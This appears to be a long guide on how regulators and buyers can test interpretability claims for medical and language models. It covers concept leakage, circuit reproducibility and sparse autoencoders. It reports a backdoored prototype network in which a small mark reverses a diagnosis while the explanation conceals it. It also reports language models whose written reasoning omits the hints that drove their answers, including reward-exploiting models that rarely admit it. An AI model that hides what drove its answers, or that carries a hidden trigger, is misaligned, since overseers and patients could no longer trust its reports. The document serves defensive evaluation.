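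A headlight among the birds is easy to notice, but few people would notice the researchers' other substitution, which used birds of species that the model was not trained to identify. The best version had 85.6% accuracy after that substitution. Substituted patches of tissue in a medical product might be just as hard to spot. A reviewer should ask for the source image of every prototype, run each one through the network and confirm that it produces the stored numbers. This check shows where the pictures came from, but not why the network matches them. How well people judge such matches is a separate question, which the HIVE user study examined.

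Baniecki and Biecek also tampered with PIP-Net, another prototype network, which they had trained on images of skin lesions and bone X-rays. They altered it so that a small mark in the image usually reversed the diagnosis. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by no more than seven percentage points, and in some versions it hardly changed. The displayed explanation could leave out the mark or present convincing evidence for the false diagnosis. Looking through the prototypes beforehand would not have exposed the tampering, because none of the pictures used to display them contained the mark.

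An attacker needs to influence training to do this, so a buyer's best protection is to know who trained the model and to check that nobody has changed it since. But medical images also contain innocent marks that correlate with a diagnosis, such as the rulers dermatologists place beside suspicious moles. A reviewer can add or remove such marks and see whether the diagnosis changes, regardless of what the explanation shows.

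An even simpler test is to submit irrelevant images. PIP-Net's design should let it abstain when it finds nothing familiar, but when Baniecki and Biecek gave their skin and bone models photographs of birds, the models treated about 65% of the photographs as familiar and never abstained.

The researchers conclude that prototype networks are not interpretable, although prototypes can help visualise what a network does. It is sensible to start by assuming the same of an untested product. The repairs by Sacha and colleagues show that an individual network can do much better than the original design, but even a perfectly placed box does not show which feature inside it produced the match.

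Vendors can test their own products with code published by Schlinge and colleagues, who compare ProtoPNet, ProtoPool and PIP-Net on four image datasets using 22 measures, 13 of them new. In one dataset, the animals appear against different backgrounds in the training and test images, which helps reveal prototypes that depend on the background. Chen and colleagues had already noticed such prototypes in the original ProtoPNet and suggested removing them after training. A vendor could report only the measures on which its model does well, so the reviewer should choose the measures before seeing any results.

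### How a correct concept can carry hidden information

Concept bottleneck models are less vulnerable to the kind of substitution that put car images among the bird prototypes. Baniecki and Biecek point out that people have labelled the concepts, so nobody can swap one picture for another unnoticed. However, these models can suffer from concept leakage, even when every concept prediction is right.

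Suppose a model has to sort images into two equally common classes, A and B, using a single concept that is present in every image. If the model used only a yes-or-no value for the concept, the value would always be "yes", so the model could only guess and its accuracy would be 50%. But the model passes a score between 0 and 1 to its final step, and it has learned to output 0.95 for images in class A and 0.85 for images in class B. The final step can put images that score above 0.90 in class A and the rest in class B, for an accuracy of 100%. Both scores mean that the concept is present, so a test of concept accuracy would also give 100%.

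*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures this as

leakage = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c),

where y is the class, c is the yes-or-no value, ĉ is the score and H is the remaining uncertainty in bits. In the example, knowing that the concept is present leaves one bit of uncertainty about the class, and knowing the score leaves none. The leakage is one bit, the most possible with two equal classes.

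This can cause errors when someone uses the explanation. A doctor who agrees that the concept is present might confirm it by raising the score from 0.85 to 1. The model would then change its classification from class B to class A. If she confirmed the concept in every image, accuracy would drop from 100% to 50%, even though every entry was correct.

*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) gives a medical example. A model recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which none of the biopsy concepts describes. The model can improve its recommendations by encoding information about spread in the value for tumour grade. A doctor who corrected the grade would also change that information, and could get a worse recommendation.

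### Leakage without an incentive to leak

Developers can train a concept bottleneck model in three ways. In joint training, the whole model learns at once, so the concept values can adapt to whatever helps the final answer. In sequential training, the concept part learns first, and the final step learns from its predictions. In independent training, the final step learns from the true concept labels instead. One might expect leakage only in joint training, where it can improve the model's final answer.

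In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) found that concept scores can carry information beyond the named concepts in sequential training too. They removed every four and five from a set of handwritten digits, then had a model decide whether each remaining digit was odd or even using only two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five". Both concepts were false for every image, so their true values were useless and accuracy should have been 50%. The model reached 69%. A score for "is a four" reflects how much an image resembles a four, and some odd and even digits differ in how much they do.

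The researchers then tried concepts with no meaning. Each grouped the images using a randomly chosen formula applied to their pixels. The model again had to classify digits as odd or even.

| Number of random concepts | Accuracy with yes-or-no values | Accuracy with scores |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

A network that used the pixels directly reached 99%. A vendor's model with a hundred medical-sounding concepts could therefore be quite accurate even if the names meant nothing. The table also shows that yes-or-no values only reduce the problem, because a hundred answers together describe an image in some detail.

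Other researchers treat yes-or-no values as a complete fix for leakage. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) attributes leakage to unrounded scores, and Parisini and colleagues say that an independently trained model with yes-or-no values has none by definition. The disagreement is partly about what counts as leakage. Parisini and colleagues are concerned with values that reveal more than the true concept would, whereas Mahinpei and colleagues also count information that a large set of concepts carries jointly. Rounding is a good fix for a model with ten well-chosen concepts but a weaker one for a model with thousands.

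Missing concepts make leakage worse. In another of their experiments, the right answer depended on three yes-or-no facts, but the model had concepts for only two. The true values of those two concepts determine the answer in half the cases and leave the rest to chance, so a model using only those values could not exceed 75% accuracy. With joint training, the model exceeded 90%. Adding an unlabelled slot for the missing fact did not solve the problem because the slot did not reliably learn that fact. A vendor should therefore have to show that its concepts, when correct, are sufficient for the task.

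### One knee finding did the work of ten

In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) looked for leakage in the knee X-ray model from the first section. They retrained it with only one of its ten clinical findings at a time and measured the error in its arthritis grades. For comparison, they predicted the grade from the true value of the same finding.

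| How the grade was predicted | Error with one finding | Error with all ten |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Joint training | 0.44 to 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Sequential training | 0.56 to 0.76 | 0.42 |
| Independent training | 0.58 to 0.79 | 0.44 |
| True values of the findings | 0.59 to 0.80 | 0.16 |

With joint training, the model did almost as well with one finding as with ten, and far better than it could have done from that finding's true value alone. The value it computed for that finding must therefore have carried much other information about the knee. A radiologist who read that value as a measure of, say, bone spurs would misunderstand the model.

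The model would still satisfy the first warranty suggested for the health authority's contract, that the grade depends on the X-ray only through the displayed values. It might also nearly satisfy the second, which covers agreement with radiologists' readings, because leakage can occur through small differences from those readings. The authority should add a limit on how much the error may rise when the product rounds each value to a grade that a radiologist could have given.

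The table also shows a remedy, independent training, which raised the error with all ten findings only from 0.42 to 0.44 and brought the one-finding models close to what the true values allow. If the vendor of a similar product chose joint training, it should explain how that choice benefits its customers.

### Whether a concept comes from the right part of the image

Margeloiu and colleagues also used saliency maps to see which pixels affected each concept in a bird model. The map for wing pattern covered the whole bird, and the one for leg colour missed the leg. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023) reports similar results, with the bird's eye appearing in the maps for many unrelated concepts. The model also correctly predicted some features not visible in the photograph.

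This evidence has two weaknesses. Saliency maps are themselves post-hoc explanations, and Margeloiu and colleagues accept that the maps may not suit these models. The bird labels are also unusual, because every photograph of a species has the same ones, whether or not the features are visible, so a model can learn to recognise the species and infer its features from that. *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (2024) argues against judging all concept models by such data, and for labels that record what each image shows. The knee findings are labelled that way, and the joint model still leaked, so better labels would not answer every criticism.

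A more direct test is to change the image. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024) covered the part of a photograph that showed a concept, then parts that showed unrelated concepts, and measured how much the model's value for the original concept changed. If a model gets tail colour from the tail, its value for tail colour should change a lot when the tail is covered and hardly at all when the wing is.

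| Images and model | Change when the relevant part is covered | Change when an unrelated part is covered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Birds, standard model | 0.113 | 0.107 |
| Birds, label-free model | 0.053 | 0.052 |
| Everyday scenes, standard model | 0.144 | 0.095 |

In the bird models, covering one part rather than another made almost no difference. Even with the tail hidden, the model could predict its colour, apparently from the head and body. That inference is reasonable for most birds, but a similar one would be dangerous in medicine. A model that infers a fracture from the general condition of a bone would miss the fracture in an unusual patient whose bone otherwise looks healthy.

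Correlated features are only part of the explanation. Raman and colleagues also made simple pictures of triangles and squares in which the shape on one side was unrelated to the shape on the other. Their deepest model identified every shape correctly, but they could still push its value for a shape from one end of the scale to the other by altering only the rest of the picture. These were worst-case changes, like those Sacha and colleagues used.

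More varied training data helped in a less demanding test that compared images with the same true concept. A vendor should be able to say how many combinations of findings its training images contain, and whether any two findings nearly always occur together.

This test and the leakage tests detect different faults. A value for bone spurs might depend only on the right pixels and still contain a hidden clue about the grade, or it might contain no such clue but come from the wrong part of the knee.

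### The leakage measures and their blind spots

Most leakage measures compare the model's concept values with the true ones. Parisini and colleagues define two such measures. The concepts-task score measures how much more information a predicted concept carries about the final answer than the true concept does. The interconcept score compares concepts in pairs, and is high when one predicted value reveals more about the other than the true values would. They report that these scores predict how models respond to corrections, and are much better at it than two impurity scores published in 2023.

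*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) uses a method that is easier to explain to a buyer. It trains one simple classifier on the true concepts and another on the model's predicted concepts. If the second classifier gives better answers, the predicted concepts must contain information that the true ones lack. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) tests another leakage measure, mainly on artificial data, where the researchers could control the conditions. The measure's stability depended on the type of classifier used to calculate it, so a vendor that quotes a leakage figure should also name the classifier.

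A low leakage score can be misleading. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) applies the two scores from Parisini and colleagues to four designs, with one training run of each. The concepts-task score was 0.052 for a standard concept bottleneck model and 0.108 for ProbCBM, which represents uncertainty about each concept. Another design, ECBM, scored only 0.002, but its concepts leaked almost nothing because ECBM predicts the answer from the image instead of from them.

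*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) counts any such route around the concepts as leakage, which would include the residual in Steerling-8B. A reviewer should therefore check for a bypass before calculating a score. One measure is not enough. ProbCBM had the most leakage of the four designs, but it distinguished relevant from unrelated parts better than the standard model did in the everyday scenes that Raman and colleagues used.

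### Run the tests on the product

The health authority could test the knee model with a few hundred X-rays that the vendor has never seen and that radiologists have graded for all ten findings. This test requires the test copy described in the section on contracts.

The reviewer should start by rounding each displayed value to the nearest grade a radiologist could give, and recalculating the arthritis grade. In the two-class example, rounding would cut accuracy from 100% to 50%. A small drop is harder to interpret, because rounding removes both extra information and uncertainty about unclear images. Training two simple classifiers, one on the model's values and one on the radiologists' grades, helps to tell them apart. Uncertainty should make the model's values worse predictors than the radiologists' grades, so if they predict better, they contain other information. Some of it may be harmless,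 such as the exact size of a bone spur, but the vendor should say what it is.

The next test is to correct the findings by hand. Correcting mistakes should bring the arthritis grade closer to the truth, and confirming a value that was already right should barely change it. In the knee models with independent training, replacing all ten predicted findings with the true ones reduces the error from 0.44 to 0.16. Parisini and colleagues consider the response to corrections the only robust indicator that a concept bottleneck model is interpretable. Vendors also advertise this feature, so they have little reason to object to the test.

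To check which part of an X-ray a model's finding comes from, radiologists should outline the relevant part of each image. The reviewer covers that part with a black patch, then does the same to an unrelated part of similar size, and compares how much the model's output changes. Black patches make an X-ray look unlike anything in the training data, so she should repeat the test using pieces of other patients' X-rays as patches.

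Comparing the concepts with random ones requires the vendor's help. The vendor shuffles the concept labels between images, so that each image has another patient's findings, and then retrains the model. A model that depends on its concepts should then do no better than chance. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports this test on standard collections of small photographs. The accuracy of a model with yes-or-no concepts fell to about chance, as it should. A label-free model, which normally gets its concepts from a language model instead of people's labels, remained almost as accurate as before. Developers like label-free models because they avoid the cost of labelling, but this result is a strong reason not to accept their concept names without evidence.

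The table includes the two tests of prototype networks that are easiest to repeat.

| Test | Result that counts against the claim | What a good result leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Round the concept values | Accuracy falls sharply | Whether a large set of concepts describes the image jointly |
| Correct concepts by hand | Corrections do not help, or confirming a right value changes the answer | Whether the concept comes from the right part of the image |
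| Cover relevant and unrelated regions | Both change the concept about equally | Whether the value also contains a clue to the final answer |
| Retrain with shuffled concept labels | Accuracy stays well above chance | Whether the real labels were accurate |
| Compress the image slightly (prototype networks) | The best-matching prototypes change | The effect of other differences, such as a new scanner |
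| Change pixels outside the box (prototype networks) | The similarity score falls or the box moves | Which feature inside the box produced the match |

None of these tests appears to have an agreed threshold. The leakage measures use different scales, so a score of 0.05 means different things on different measures, and ECBM shows that even a score near zero can be a bad sign. A reviewer has to set limits for each product, preferably before the vendor sees the test images.

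Those limits should depend on how people will use the explanation. If radiologists will correct the findings, the buyer could require that confirming a correct value changes the arthritis grade in no more than one case in a hundred. If they will only read the findings, the rise in error after rounding matters more. The number of test images also limits how strict a threshold can be. With 500 images, a measured accuracy of 80% has a margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points, so enforcing a limit of one point will take several thousand images.

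## Test explanations offered for language models

The vendor of a general language model may offer a circuit (a small set of components that supposedly produces a behaviour), a list of readable internal features, or the reasoning the model writes before its answer, because it has no points table or short list of clinical findings to provide. Circuits and features are usually post-hoc explanations. Written reasoning comes from the model itself, but the model can also compute things it never writes down. This evidence can be useful, but it doesn't make an ordinary language model inherently interpretable. Only models with a special structure might qualify, such as Steerling-8B with its named concepts, or the models with few connections described below.

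### Would a second auditor find the same circuit?

To find a circuit, an analyst chooses a behaviour, switches off parts of the model and keeps a small set of parts that still produces it. Faster methods estimate the effect of switching off each part. A vendor might tell a regulator that a few components in the model's late layers are responsible for the behaviour. If that is true, another competent analyst should reach the same conclusion.

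Mahale (2026) sets a standard for audits in *Explanation Multiplicity*: "An audit means two auditors reach the same conclusion." The study measured how often two analysts would agree if they used the same model and software but different reasonable settings. The model was GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 12 layers, and it had to complete sentences such as "After Anna and Tom had lunch, Tom gave the bill to", where the right answer is "Anna".

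Mahale varied seven choices, using only options from published software, and fixed the analysis plan before the main run. Code turned each circuit into a short statement like one a vendor might put in its Annex IV file. The statement gave the layers mainly responsible (early, middle or late) and the circuit's rough size. Two randomly chosen combinations of settings produced different statements 73.2% of the time. The last column shows how often the statements would still differ if everyone made the same choice for that row.

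| Choice | Options | Disagreement if standardised |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How to measure the circuit's performance | 4 | 59.4% |
| How to switch off a component | 7 | 70.1% |
| How to rank the connections | 7, one of which failed to run | 70.2% |
| Where to set the threshold that decides the circuit's size | 3 | 70.7% |
| Which altered sentences to compare with | 4 | 70.9% |
| How to word the prompts | 2 | 72.3% |
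| Which random sample of prompts to use | 5 | 73.1% |

Suppose four of ten analysts attribute a model's behaviour to the early layers, three to the middle and three to the late. Of the 45 pairs of analysts, 33 (73%) disagree. In the study, the most common statement (41% of results) attributed the behaviour to a large circuit, mostly in the early layers. The next most common (28%) attributed it to a small circuit in the late layers.

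Part of this disagreement came from comparing circuits of different sizes. When Mahale removed size from the statement and compared only circuits with the same number of connections, disagreement fell to 27.1%. That figure understates the disagreement among smaller circuits, because more than a third of the circuits had at least 5,000 connections, and all of these produced the same statement. Among circuits of any one size up to 2,000 connections, disagreement ranged from 34% to 58%.

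A vendor could reply that different circuits may be equivalent descriptions of one mechanism. When Mahale checked whether the circuits got the same prompts right, pairs agreed on 60% of prompts, almost exactly what chance would produce given how often each circuit was right. The median pair also shared only 4% of its connections.

With size held fixed, statements from real circuits disagreed 27.5% of the time, compared with 42.3% for circuits made of randomly chosen connections, so the real circuits did contain information. But random circuits with 1,000 or more connections always produced the same statement, because they touched every component in the model. Mahale proposes accepting a circuit claim only if at least 80%, 90% or 95% of reasonable analyses support it. Those random circuits would score 100%, so a regulator that adopts the rule should also require the claim to do better than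 a random control.

This evidence comes from one small, old model and one task. Mahale has planned a replication on another model, Pythia-160m, but had not run it when the paper appeared. More than half of the 15,840 combinations that ran produced no circuit good enough to count, and 52% of the rest came from one of the four performance measures. A vendor could also fairly object that experts would not choose settings at random, but it should then justify its settings before it sees the results.

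Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, found a similar problem in larger models they had trained to predict steps in simple proofs. They compared circuits from an ordinary model with circuits from a version with fewer connections. The circuits seemed to share many attention heads, which are components that move information between words. But many heads had tied scores, and the software always broke ties in the same way. When the researchers broke ties at random instead, the overlap fell sharply.

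Even a circuit that reproduces the model's behaviour may do so by a different route from the model's. Suppose a model works out a city's country and then the country's currency. A replacement network built to trace circuits might go straight from the city to the currency and still give the same answers. A reviewer who relied on the replacement would then wrongly conclude that the model never identifies the country. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this kind of shortcut in a toy model whose real mechanism the researchers knew.

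### Models with few connections

OpenAI has tried to make circuits easier to find by changing the model. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small language models on Python code while forcing most of their weights to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each component had few connections to follow. Across 20 simple tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted text equally well. One circuit, which chooses the right quotation mark to end a string, has nine connections.

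The best evidence in the paper is two successful predictions, which provide support that a merely sensible-looking diagram could not. One circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It estimates how deeply the list is nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that a stray open bracket in a comment would make the model close too many brackets, and that a very long list would dilute the average and make it close too few. Both failures occurred, and the long lists also caused errors in ordinary models of similar ability.

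But these models are very different from most products on sale. They need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues had not managed to keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. The researchers also expect that sparse models of this kind will never match the most capable systems. They chose three circuits because they looked simple, and interpreting each one by hand took about a day.

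Drori (2026), in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the main experiment and mostly confirmed that sparse models have smaller circuits. Drori then tried to extract a circuit for a nonsense task: predicting "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The procedure found a circuit with about 30 components that was more than 95% accurate. A circuit for the real task of choosing "he" or "she" needed about ten. The model had no reason to learn the nonsense rule, so the procedure must have assembled the circuit from parts that served other purposes.

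In another test, Drori ran the extraction 100 times on sentences that mentioned a man and a woman. Of the 77 circuits that performed well enough, many failed completely on sentences about two people of the same gender, although the full model got 81% of those right. Drori attributes these failures to the extraction method rather than to sparse training. The replication switched components off by setting them to zero. OpenAI had set them to their average values, which Drori accepts may give more faithful circuits.

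Later evidence about the sparse models themselves is more favourable. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that researchers could interpret a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights individually, far more than in ordinary models. A vendor that uses a small sparse model for a narrow task could therefore reasonably claim that it is inherently interpretable, but would still need to show that its circuits predict what the full model does.

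### Readable features and random controls

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites a model's internal numbers as a combination of features. It may have tens of thousands of features but uses only a few at once. Another language model reads the passages that activate each feature most strongly and suggests a name, such as "mathematical expressions". A vendor could display the names of the active features as the explanation for an answer. This would support the vendor's claim only if each name predicted when its feature is active and changing the feature changed the output as the name suggests.

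Features extracted from a model can look meaningful even when the model has learned nothing. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) applied autoencoders to untrained models with random weights and found features about as easy to interpret as those from trained models.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and randomised part of the autoencoder. Each autoencoder feature has a direction, which is the pattern it adds to the model's internal numbers, and an activation rule, which determines when it switches on. One baseline used random directions, another used random activation rules, and a third let the directions move only slightly from a random start. The table gives scores for one layer of Google's Gemma-2-2B, with 1 as the best possible score.

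| Measure | Trained autoencoder | Directions kept near random | Random directions | Random activation rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reconstructing the model's internal numbers | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Detecting a concept from one feature | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Changing one fact and leaving others alone | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

A language model given only a feature's name was right 90% of the time about whether a passage would activate the feature when the autoencoder was trained normally, and 88% of the time when its directions were kept near random. The test was quite easy, though, because it compared passages that activated the feature with random ones that didn't. A harder test would use near misses, such as passages about measurements when the feature is named "mathematical expressions".

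The near-random baseline can still learn a good deal. Korznikov and colleagues required each direction to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. Such a direction can still have a similarity of 0.6 with a real feature, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. But when the researchers raised the minimum to 0.95, which leaves room for a similarity of only 0.31, the scores for detecting concepts and changing facts were still 0.64 and 0.68.

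In 30 comparisons with baselines across two language models, trained autoencoders were significantly better at reconstruction in all 30, at detecting concepts in 21 and at changing facts in 20. But some of the measures were too weak to separate good features from bad. In Llama-3-8B, a model from Meta, one baseline reconstructed nothing and detected concepts no better than chance, yet it scored 0.485 for changing facts, against 0.527 for the trained version. A vendor's score of about 0.5 on that test is therefore almost no evidence that its features are good.

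Korznikov and colleagues also created artificial data from 3,200 known features. Three of the four autoencoder designs reconstructed 71% of the variation in the data but recovered only 7–9% of the features. The fourth recovered 43%. A high reconstruction score is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the features a model uses.

Nobody appears to have published a direct reply. The paper responds to one likely objection, that features may be meaningful in groups even if they aren't individually. When the researchers used the best five features for each concept instead of one, the best baseline still came within 3% to 8% of the trained version. They describe their work as a criticism of current tests, not a verdict against autoencoders. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin supports this criticism with an audit of the standard test suite and concludes that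 two of its measures should not be used.

Even a correctly identified feature needs to be tested by intervening on it. According to *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026), a feature's direction can match the right concept even though the feature never activates when the concept is present. Measuring the direction further would not reveal this fault.

### Written reasoning

A model's stated reasoning can help someone check an answer even if it is a poor record of how the model produced it. Suppose a model recommends refusing a benefit and writes that the applicant's savings of €9,000 exceed the limit of €8,000. A caseworker can look up both figures and reject the recommendation if either is wrong. But the explanation doesn't show that the savings caused the recommendation. The applicant's surname might have caused it, and the model might then have generated a more acceptable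 reason. OncoFlow's displayed steps had the same limitation. A vendor that offers reasoning as an aid to checking has to show that people catch more errors with it, while one that offers it as a record has to show that it includes what influenced the answer.

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tested whether a model's written reasoning shows how it reached its answer. They asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to one answer. The six kinds of hint included a user's stated opinion and an answer hidden in the question's metadata. When a hint changed a model's answer, the researchers checked whether the reasoning mentioned it. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint also tended to be longer, so a detailed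 explanation was not evidence of a faithful one. Models rewarded in training for exploiting hints mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

Young repeated the design with 12 models whose weights are public, using 498 questions and 41,832 runs. The hints changed 10,276 answers. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and differed more by model family and training method than by size. The rates were lowest for hints that relied on consistency (35.5%) or on a user's opinion (53.9%).

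These figures depend on what counts as an acknowledgement. Three ways of classifying the same cases gave overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the models' raw reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers. Young suggests that the models suppress the acknowledgement, though final answers may omit it just because they are short. Either way, a buyer who sees only the final answer will miss most of the evidence.

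Hint tests cover only the influences that a tester thinks to plant. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes detecting unfaithful reasoning by asking contradictory questions and looking for incompatible arguments. For example, a bank could ask whether loan A is riskier than loan B, and then whether B is riskier than A. If the model answers yes both times and gives plausible reasons for each answer, at least one set of reasons is unreliable. The paper also reports that models trained to reason at length do better than others but are still not entirely faithful.

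Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, distinguish three ways in which reasoning can fail as a record, each with its own test:

| What goes wrong | How to test for it |
| --- | --- |
| The model settles on an answer and then writes a justification | Plant a hint and see whether the reasoning mentions it |
| The model needs room to compute, but the words don't describe the computation | Change or delete steps and see whether the answer changes as it should |
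| The exact wording carries hidden information | Paraphrase the reasoning and see whether performance falls |

According to Davies and Bearman, none of the three leading American developers publishes results for all three. Anthropic's internal scores for unfaithful reasoning have improved in its more powerful models, though the problem persists. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it reported "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability", meaning that the model's written reasoning had become less useful for spotting bad behaviour. The model can also complete many more tasks without writing any reasoning, and on those tasks any steps it does write need not affect the answer. Because results can change from one model to the next, a vendor should repeat the tests whenever it changes the underlying model.

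### Tests to ask for now

Although researchers haven't agreed on a standard, a regulator can already ask for repeat analyses by separate teams, interventions with results predicted in advance, and random controls.

| Evidence | Separate teams | Predicted intervention | Random control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Circuit | Each team chooses its own settings and reports which components matter | Alter the input or switch off a component, and predict the full model's response | The same number of random connections, and a circuit for a nonsense task |
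| Features | Each team trains its own autoencoder and explains the same cases | Strengthen or weaken a feature, and predict the change in output | An autoencoder with random parts, and random features changed by a similar amount |
| Written reasoning | Each team writes its own hints and classifies the same responses | Change a fact in the reasoning, and predict the new answer | Reasoning from an unrelated case, or meaningless text of the same length |

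Agreement between the vendor and one consultant is weak evidence. With the mix of statements Mahale found, two analysts who chose their settings at random would agree 27% of the time. Three would all agree 9% of the time, and five about 1.4%. The teams should record their settings before they start and should not see each other's results until they finish.

Predictions also need to be specific enough to fail. The vendor could list 20 changes and say whether each will make a particular answer more or less likely. Someone guessing at random would get 15 or more right only about 2% of the time. The regulator should choose some of the changes itself, because the vendor may already know the results of its own.

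Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, also ask whether the method does better than a simple alternative such as rewording the prompt. They note that most interpretability methods require access to a model's weights. A vendor that builds on another company's closed model may be unable to provide this. Tests of written reasoning need less access, but the reviewer should see the raw text, not a summary. Davies and Bearman recommend giving qualified outsiders access to the raw text, and some developers have already shared it with METR, an independent evaluator. If the vendor can't arrange this, a reviewer can still plant hints and ask contradictory questions through the ordinary product, but can judge only the explanations that users see.

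## Test whether the intended users can use the explanation

An explanation can match the model exactly and still not help the person reading it. A doctor may misunderstand it, or may find it so reassuring that she stops checking the answer. Faithfulness tests can't reveal these problems because they don't involve the product's users. A buyer has to test the product with the people who will use it, include cases the model gets wrong, and count how often those users notice the errors.

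### Why trust is a poor measure

Asking users whether they like or trust an explanation is easier than testing whether they can use it, and the answers are usually favourable. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. Trust increased in 24 of the 33 studies that measured it directly. But only six studies directly tested whether explanations made clinicians less likely to accept wrong outputs. Two found an improvement, both with designs intended to counter over-reliance, two found harm, and the other two found mixed results or no effect. In one of the studies that found harm, clinicians accepted 86% of the outputs that the researchers had deliberately made wrong.

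Self-reported trust is also a poor predictor of how much people rely on a model. *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (2026) describes a study of 223 dermatologists in which it accounted for at most 24% of the variation in reliance. Self-rated understanding can be unreliable too. Ud Din and colleagues cite a study of 27 ophthalmologists whose ratings of how well they understood a model's outputs often differed from their actual understanding.

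### Three levels of testing

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) sets out three ways to evaluate an explanation. The right-hand column applies them to the knee X-ray model from earlier sections.

| Level | Who takes part | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Application-grounded | Intended users doing the real task | Radiologists grade X-rays with the product, and the tester counts their mistakes |
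| Human-grounded | Any suitable people doing a simplified task | Volunteers see the ten findings and predict which grade the model will give |
| Functionally-grounded | Nobody | The tester counts how many findings the explanation contains |

Counting findings is easy, but it is informative only if someone has already shown that people cope better with fewer of them. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider such proxies most suitable for kinds of model that have already been tested with people. They also allow proxies when a method is immature or an experiment on people would be unethical, but these conditions rarely apply to a vendor with a finished product.

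Simplified tasks suit some audiences. Someone refused a loan mainly needs to know what would have changed the decision, so a tester could show people an explanation and ask them to name such a change. But a radiologist has to notice when the model is wrong, so asking radiologists to predict its output would test a different skill.

Few researchers test their explanations on people. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found 18,254 papers on explainable AI in the Scopus database. They read the 253 whose titles or abstracts contained a word such as "human" or "user" just before one such as "test", "evaluation" or "interview". Of these, 128 had tested an explanation on people, or 0.7% of the 18,254.

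The true share is probably higher. The search terms did not include "study", so an abstract that mentioned only a "user study" would not have counted. Suh and colleagues cite an earlier review of 300 papers from leading AI conferences, which found that about a fifth had tested with users. They argue that even a tenfold error would leave the share at only 7%. Some of the papers that failed their check claimed that a model explainable by design needed no human experiment, and vendors of inherently interpretable models make the same assumption.

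### A clear formula made people miss mistakes

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested that assumption in four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. Each participant was given a version with either two inputs (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and saw either the formula or only the predicted price. The predictions were the same for almost every apartment, so differences in behaviour had to come from the presentation.

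In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the two-input model's formula were best at predicting the model's output. They were also more confident in its predictions than people who saw the eight-input model without its formula, but they didn't follow those predictions any more closely. The model was more accurate than the participants on ordinary apartments, so they would have done better to copy its predictions.

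The experiment also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 per bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it priced the apartment far too high. Participants who were shown the formula could see why, yet they corrected the price less than participants who weren't shown it. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices typical of the whole United States, gave the same result.

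In the third experiment, 1,000 people wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model, and the formula no longer made a significant difference to how much they corrected the model. The researchers suspected that the numbers in the formula had distracted people from the odd layout, and that predicting the model's price had anchored people to that price. So in the last experiment, they dropped the prediction step and warned some of the 800 participants that the layout was unusual. People who saw the formula again corrected the model less if they got no warning, but there was no significant difference among those who were warned.

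The participants were lay people using one simple model, and the result on mistakes comes from very few apartments, so we can't conclude that formulas generally do harm. But the formula was a complete and perfectly faithful explanation, and it did not help people catch the model's errors. The warning is also an easy remedy that a vendor could build into a product.

### HIVE and the bird pictures

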